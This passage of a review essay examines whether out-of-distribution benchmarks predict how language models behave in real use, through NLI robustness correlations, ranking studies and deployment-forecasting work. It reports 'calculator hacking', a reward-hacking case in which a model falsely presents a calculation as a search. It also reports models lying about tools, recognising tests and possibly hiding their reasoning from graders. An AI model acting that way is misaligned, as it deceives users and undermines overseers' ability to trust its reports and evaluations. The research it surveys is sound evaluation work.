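The sign of the partial correlations depended on the model and the training set. Two OOD sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. If models had a general robustness separate from ID performance, the partial correlations should have been mostly positive. They also didn't become consistently stronger in larger models.

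The final scores also show that a single OOD set can be misleading. These are the averages for the largest model of each family, trained on 128 SNLI examples. Random guessing would score 50%, because the researchers removed the "neutral" items.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
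| RTE (general inference) | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS (pairs with scrambled word order) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI but did no better than guessing on PAWS, so a high MNLI score doesn't guarantee good inference on unfamiliar text. OLMo2 32B scored slightly lower than OPT 30B on MNLI and 20 points higher on PAWS, but it wasn't more robust in general, because it scored 16 points lower on SciTail.

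### How far to trust the changing signs

Many of the scores are too close to chance to be informative. With 128 training examples, every OPT model scored within four points of 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, whichever dataset it learned from. Of the 21 possible pairs of OOD sets, 15 include at least one of these three. If a model is guessing, small changes in its score may depend mostly on how often it answers "yes". The mix of right answers in each set could then be enough to produce a positive or negative correlation, as with the toxicity datasets. The results for OLMo2 32B are more useful, since it was well above chance on most sets.

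Checkpoints from the same run are also not independent, because each one develops from the one before. Two unrelated quantities that both drift slowly often correlate strongly by chance, and the correlation is as likely to be negative as positive. This could explain why the sign changes from model to model. Having many checkpoints doesn't solve this, because they come from only three runs per model. To find out whether a negative correlation is a real property of a model, researchers could calculate it separately for each of many new runs and see whether the sign stays the same.

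Training on 128 examples or fewer is also unusual for a task with hundreds of thousands available, and it made some results erratic. OLMo2 32B averaged 81.8% on SNLI after training on MNLI, with a standard deviation of 24.8 points over the three runs. The researchers also updated only a small set of added weights and had the models answer "Yes" or "No" in words. Results might be steadier with full training, but the BERT experiments used the full MNLI training set and still showed large differences between runs and weak correlations between tests.

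The researchers also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test sets during pretraining. They tried two methods of detecting this, with mostly inconclusive results, although they found no sign that the models had memorized whole test sets. A model that had seen PAWS but not SciTail could do unexpectedly well on PAWS for reasons unrelated to robustness.

Because of these problems, the study is better evidence against assuming that results carry over from one OOD test to another than for any particular negative relationship between them. It also covers only natural language inference.

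### Rankings of different models

An earlier study, *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023), reached a similar conclusion by comparing different models. It tested compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, by ranking six kinds of model on 18 ways of splitting four datasets into training and test data. The models translated sentences and commands into formal expressions, database queries or sequences of actions, although *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* describes the task as natural language inference.

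The average τ between the rankings from two different splits was 0.22, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a τ of at least 0.7. Repeating the training with new seeds and comparing rankings on the same split gave an average τ of 0.76. So changing the seeds altered the rankings somewhat, but changing the split altered them much more.

Sun and colleagues didn't control for in-distribution scores, which normally makes tests seem to agree more than they should. The low agreement they found is therefore stronger evidence against a general ability than it would be with that control. Scores near the top or bottom of the scale don't seem to explain the result, since average accuracy had almost no correlation with how well two rankings agreed (r = 0.026). But six models make only 15 pairs, so each τ is a rough estimate.

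Tests of the same skill didn't reliably agree either. Four splits, one in each dataset, tested whether models could handle longer examples than they had trained on, and the values of τ between these splits ranged from −0.09 to 0.54. By contrast, the ID ranking from a random split of GeoQuery closely matched the OOD ranking from a compositional split of another dataset, Spider (τ = 0.84).

### Claims based on one run or one test set

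If two methods are compared on HANS with one training run each, chance can easily determine which looks better. The scores of McCoy and colleagues' copies had a standard deviation of 12 points on the lexical overlap items. If two equally good training methods both have that spread, single runs of each will differ by more than 17 points about a third of the time. With ten runs of each, the averages will differ by more than about 11 points only one time in twenty.

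Training details that papers may not report can affect results as much as the seed does. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports results for BERT-base trained with two different training programs. MNLI accuracy was about 84% with both, but average HANS accuracy was 54% with one and 69% with the other.

Larger models can have the same problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied more between these runs than with any change they had made to the data or training method, and they had to abandon five conclusions they had already written down. They estimated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version. Other measurements, such as the language the model reasoned in, were the same in all three runs, so the number of runs needed depends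 on what researchers measure.

Averaging over runs is the right way to compare training methods, but a developer deploys only one model. A method with a good average can still produce a bad model, so the developer has to test the one that people will use. D'Amour and colleagues likewise say that a single stress-test result describes one trained model, not its architecture or learning algorithm.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* recommends testing on more OOD sets, which makes it more likely that one of them will expose a weakness. But if results on different sets are unrelated once ID performance is accounted for, passing seven of them gives little extra reason to expect a pass on an eighth. A developer who expects scrambled word order in real use therefore needs to test on scrambled word order, even if the model scores well on MNLI.

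## Evidence from use: benchmark scores, real tasks and reported failures

Researchers have rarely compared benchmark scores with the errors that models later made in real use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of AI evaluation. Many benchmarks also lack weaker kinds of evidence. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of which offered any evidence that they measure what they claim to.

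Privacy makes failures in real use hard to study. AI companies hold the records of what people ask and how the models answer, and they usually can't share them with outsiders, according to Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). Nobody labels the errors, either. For example, a company that runs a detector of AI-written text doesn't learn who wrote the texts people submit, as Ren, Raghavan and Garg point out in *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026). Models also change quickly. OpenAI deployed at least four versions of its GPT-5 reasoning model between August 2025 and March 2026, so users may have moved on before anyone finishes studying one version's errors.

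A 2025 study by Alaa and colleagues, one of the few direct comparisons, found that scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical knowledge, correlated only weakly with clinical performance (cited in Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*).

### Tasks that stand in for real use

Without deployment records, researchers can still check whether a benchmark predicts performance on tasks closer to real use. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) did this for commonsense reasoning in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They tested 23 models from six families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on four popular benchmarks and a reworked version of each. The four include WinoGrande, where models identify what an ambiguous word refers to, and HellaSwag, where they pick the plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The reworked versions had problem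 items filtered out or the text paraphrased. The researchers then tested the same models on eight other tasks, such as recognizing indirect requests and reasoning about someone's false beliefs.

The benchmarks poorly predicted which model would do best on a task. A model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average, compared with about 7.7 places if 23 models were shuffled at random. On average, the top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task had at most about one model in common.

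Some tasks were much easier to predict than others. WinoGrande had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, while some benchmarks had negative correlations with a task about what speakers imply. Gevers and Daelemans tested whether commonsense scores improve predictions made from more easily obtained information. They fitted a formula to five model families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth. When the formula used only model size and three general benchmarks, R² for the false-belief task was −0.28, worse than predicting the average for every model. Adding the commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, a task about whether a series of physical events makes sense, R² rose from 0.04 to 0.45.

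No version of the formula beat the average for sarcasm or for CEI, a task about speakers' emotions. But CEI has only 31 questions, so each model's score has a margin of error of up to 18 points. No benchmark could predict such noisy scores well.

The reworked benchmarks are the most relevant to shortcuts, because researchers often justify such revisions by showing that the new items contain fewer misleading cues. None of the four consistently predicted performance on the tasks better than its original. WinoWhat, a paraphrase of WinoGrande, had a correlation of 0.35 with the false-belief task, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. This doesn't prove that WinoGrande is the better test of common sense, because if it and the false-belief task can both be solved using the same shallow cue, removing that cue from one of them would weaken the correlation even if the new version measures reasoning better.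 Gevers and Daelemans didn't measure how much the models relied on such cues.

### Economic benchmarks and release dates

Zhu studied whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that general tests don't. The data come from a public leaderboard on July 6, 2026. It had 12 suitable benchmarks, four of them economic. Scores on all 12 were available for 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting).

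Zhu first ran a structural test to check whether the economic scores vary together in a way that the other scores don't, and found that they don't. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and no separate economic factor met the standard Zhu had set in advance. In a predictive test, however, three factors did slightly better than one average. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those 11 explained 77.1% of the variation, and a summary with three factors explained 80.8%. This gain was statistically clear with linear methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees. The three factors also predicted the non-economic benchmarks better than a single average did, so the gain isn't evidence of a specifically economic skill.

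Both of Zhu's tests use only leaderboard data, so they don't show whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks. They do show that release date would complicate such a test, since it alone explained about half of the variation in the general factor. If newer models do better on nearly everything, almost any benchmark will appear to predict success in use when the comparison includes models released a year apart. Model size caused the same problem in the comparison of question-answering models. Zhu suggests comparing models released at around the same time.

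Neither study used strictly OOD test sets, since it is unclear what counts as OOD for models with such broad pretraining. But an OOD benchmark has to meet the same standard of predicting performance on real tasks better than model size, release date and the scores a developer already has. Removing a shortcut from the test doesn't guarantee that it will.

Benchmarks may lose some predictive power by giving every question equal weight. Gutierrez and colleagues took the answers of more than 4,000 models to about 21,000 benchmark questions and learned new weights to make the totals match a ranking of the models by helpfulness. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, which they left out of the fitting, the rank correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.71. With a ranking from a different automated judge, it rose only from 0.04 to 0.33. Both judges were reward models, trained to imitate people's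 preferences, so their rankings are also a substitute for evidence from real use.

### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI has compared forecasts with deployment more directly. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. An unreleased OpenAI model then wrote the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools, and the researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast. After the release, they ran the same grader on real replies.

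Testing a model on inputs from actual use avoids having to guess how often a cue will mislead it in deployment. If the complaints desk ran last month's messages through the exclamation-mark classifier and checked the results, it would find the accuracy of about 77.5%, even if nobody had suspected that the classifier relied on exclamation marks.

Williams and colleagues tested their forecasts mainly on GPT-5.4. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated their method after the model's release. They compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first used what OpenAI calls challenging prompts, real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The second assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

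| Rival forecast for GPT-5.4 | Kinds of misbehavior compared | Simulation was closer |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 9 kinds of disallowed content | 6 |
| No change | All 20 | 11 |
| No change | The 11 whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 |
| No change | The 9 whose rate changed by less | 3 |

When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, close to chance, while the simulation was right 92% of the time on the same kinds of misbehavior. These prompts are the closest to a challenge set of everything OpenAI compared with deployment, because they were selected for causing failures. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.2 documentation that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic. The 54% result suggests that they are also unreliable for comparing one model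 with the next.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between the simulation's forecasts and the real rates, over 60 combinations of model and misbehavior. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easy to get. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same. It did better where rates changed a lot, but a developer can't know in advance which rates those will be.

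The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulation. The results still differed from the real ones, so the simulated environment must have been unrealistic, for example in how its tools worked. Without this problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For these releases, changes in what people asked mattered less than differences between the test environment and the product.

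The comparison can't detect the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, both rates will be half of what they should be and the forecast will still look accurate. The ChatGPT forecasts also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, and their 20 categories cover misbehavior, not ordinary wrong answers. Williams and colleagues tested coding agents separately, using about 120,000 records of agents' work for OpenAI employees, with another language model simulating the tools. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own work, it misbehaved about as often as it had in actual use. The study is good evidence that developers can forecast failure rates from representative inputs, but it doesn't measure how many of the failures came from shortcuts.

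### Old public chats as a test set

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, but they can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll tried WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to make public. WildChat comes from a different source than recent ChatGPT traffic, so it is the closest thing to an OOD test set that any study discussed here has checked against deployment, though it is unclear how much it resembles the models' training data.

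Five OpenAI models answered about 100,000 of these conversations, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior with the rates in real use. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For each kind of misbehavior, Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models by their rates in WildChat and in real use. The average rank correlation was 0.57, a rough figure because each ranking had at most five models.

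Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison for three of the models. The better of two models could be identified from WildChat 63.9% of the time, which is more than chance. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic.

The average error understates how poorly the test set predicted misbehavior where people's use of AI had changed most. For six kinds of misbehavior connected with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so the sample contains little that resembles long tasks with tools.

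Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios. The two put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. They agreed with each other much more closely than WildChat did with real use, even though Petri is meant to find rarer and more serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may largely reflect a model's general quality. If so, agreement between two tests is weak evidence that either would predict a particular failure in use.

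### Detectors that miss a new model

Case histories can show how earlier tests missed particular failures. Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which AI systems did well on benchmarks but disappointed in use. They looked for such cases, so the number doesn't indicate how common they are. Most of the cases also have little to do with shortcuts. In one, about 40% of the programs written by an AI system had security flaws, and a test of whether code works wouldn't check for those.

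AI-text detectors are a better example. The company behind Pangram, a commercial detector, claims 99% accuracy, and independent estimates have been similar. Ren and colleagues asked various language models to rewrite scientific abstracts and ran Pangram on the results. It was nearly perfect on text from older models, but it labeled only 34% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5.4, then newly released, as wholly or partly AI-written.

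Human writing changes too. Ren and colleagues took another published method, which estimates how much of a collection is AI-written, and trained it on abstracts from 2010. It then estimated that a language model had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true share was close to zero.

An OOD test could easily have caught the second failure. Almost nobody used chatbots to write abstracts in 2020, so abstracts from that year can be assumed to be human-written. For abstracts written today, a researcher would have to pay for text known to be human. The first failure was harder to foresee. A test on models that Pangram's developers had never used would count as OOD, but Pangram would have passed if those models wrote like the older ones. To catch the failure, the test had to include GPT-5.4 or a model that writes like it.

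A shortcut is a plausible cause of both failures. Ren and colleagues found that their own detectors could separate human text from AI text almost perfectly, even one sentence at a time, when trained on the right kind of data. The failures therefore don't mean that the texts had become impossible to tell apart. The detectors that failed had apparently learned features of particular models or of a particular period, but the researchers didn't identify those features.

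### Right answers with a hidden fault

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found in hindsight that an automated search through simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. Old WildChat conversations also triggered it at a rate similar to that in real use, so inputs from another source were enough to produce the failure.

An accuracy score on those same inputs could still have missed calculator hacking, because a sum worked out in a browser can be correct even when the model falsely presents the calculation as a search. The agent that learned to search whenever a meaningless source label appeared had the same kind of fault, since its accuracy hardly changed. OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. That classification makes a shortcut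 likely, but the deployment studies measured how often the behavior occurred and did not test what caused it.

OpenAI has traced another odd habit, ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, to a reward signal that accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. The signal was used to train a "Nerdy" personality. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy personality wrote 2.5% of the responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times the rate per response of the rest of ChatGPT. The habit also spread to the other personalities during training.

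Creature words were a spurious feature because they went with a high reward in training but don't make an answer better. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed this as soon as they began testing it.

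This case has the best evidence for a cause and is the least serious of these cases. A benchmark that checks only whether the answer is right would give full marks to a correct explanation that mentions a goblin. Counting the word "goblin" would have exposed the habit on almost any set of prompts, but someone had to think of doing so.

### What an accuracy score can't register

An OOD accuracy score can reveal a failure if the test contains enough inputs that cause it and someone knows the right answers. Both conditions hold for the detectors' failures once a researcher has labeled text from the new model or the later period. Other failures do not show up in the score, however carefully the developer chooses the test set.

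Some failures are too rare for a benchmark to catch. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a test with a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing an example, and a typical OOD set is far smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating how likely each test query is to produce a failure, rather than waiting for one to occur. The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries increases, so a small test can forecast the risk from a much larger number. But the method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment, so it doesn't account for a change in distribution.

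A score can also go out of date while the model is still in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehavior varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. They couldn't separate the effect of users' changing habits from that of OpenAI's product updates, but either would make a pre-release score less accurate.

People also respond to what a system does. Someone who sees that a detector has flagged a text can edit it and try again, so the texts that reach the detector depend on its earlier results. A fixed test set can't reproduce this. In education, a tool may do harm even if every answer it gives is correct. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe AI tools that helped students finish tasks but often didn't improve what the students remembered later.

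Models can also recognize many tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from an evaluation or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard evaluations, which included a mathematics exam and a set of programming tasks, and misclassified only 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations. It seemed to rely mainly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use. Taking the questions from a new source won't fix this if they still look like exam questions.

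A grader who sees only the answer can't tell whether a model reached a right answer in the wrong way. OpenAI's graders could also read the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error of the WildChat forecasts for misaligned behavior rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for cases in which a model concealed its uncertainty. Access to the reasoning may become less useful if future models leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions, as Williams and colleagues warn they could.
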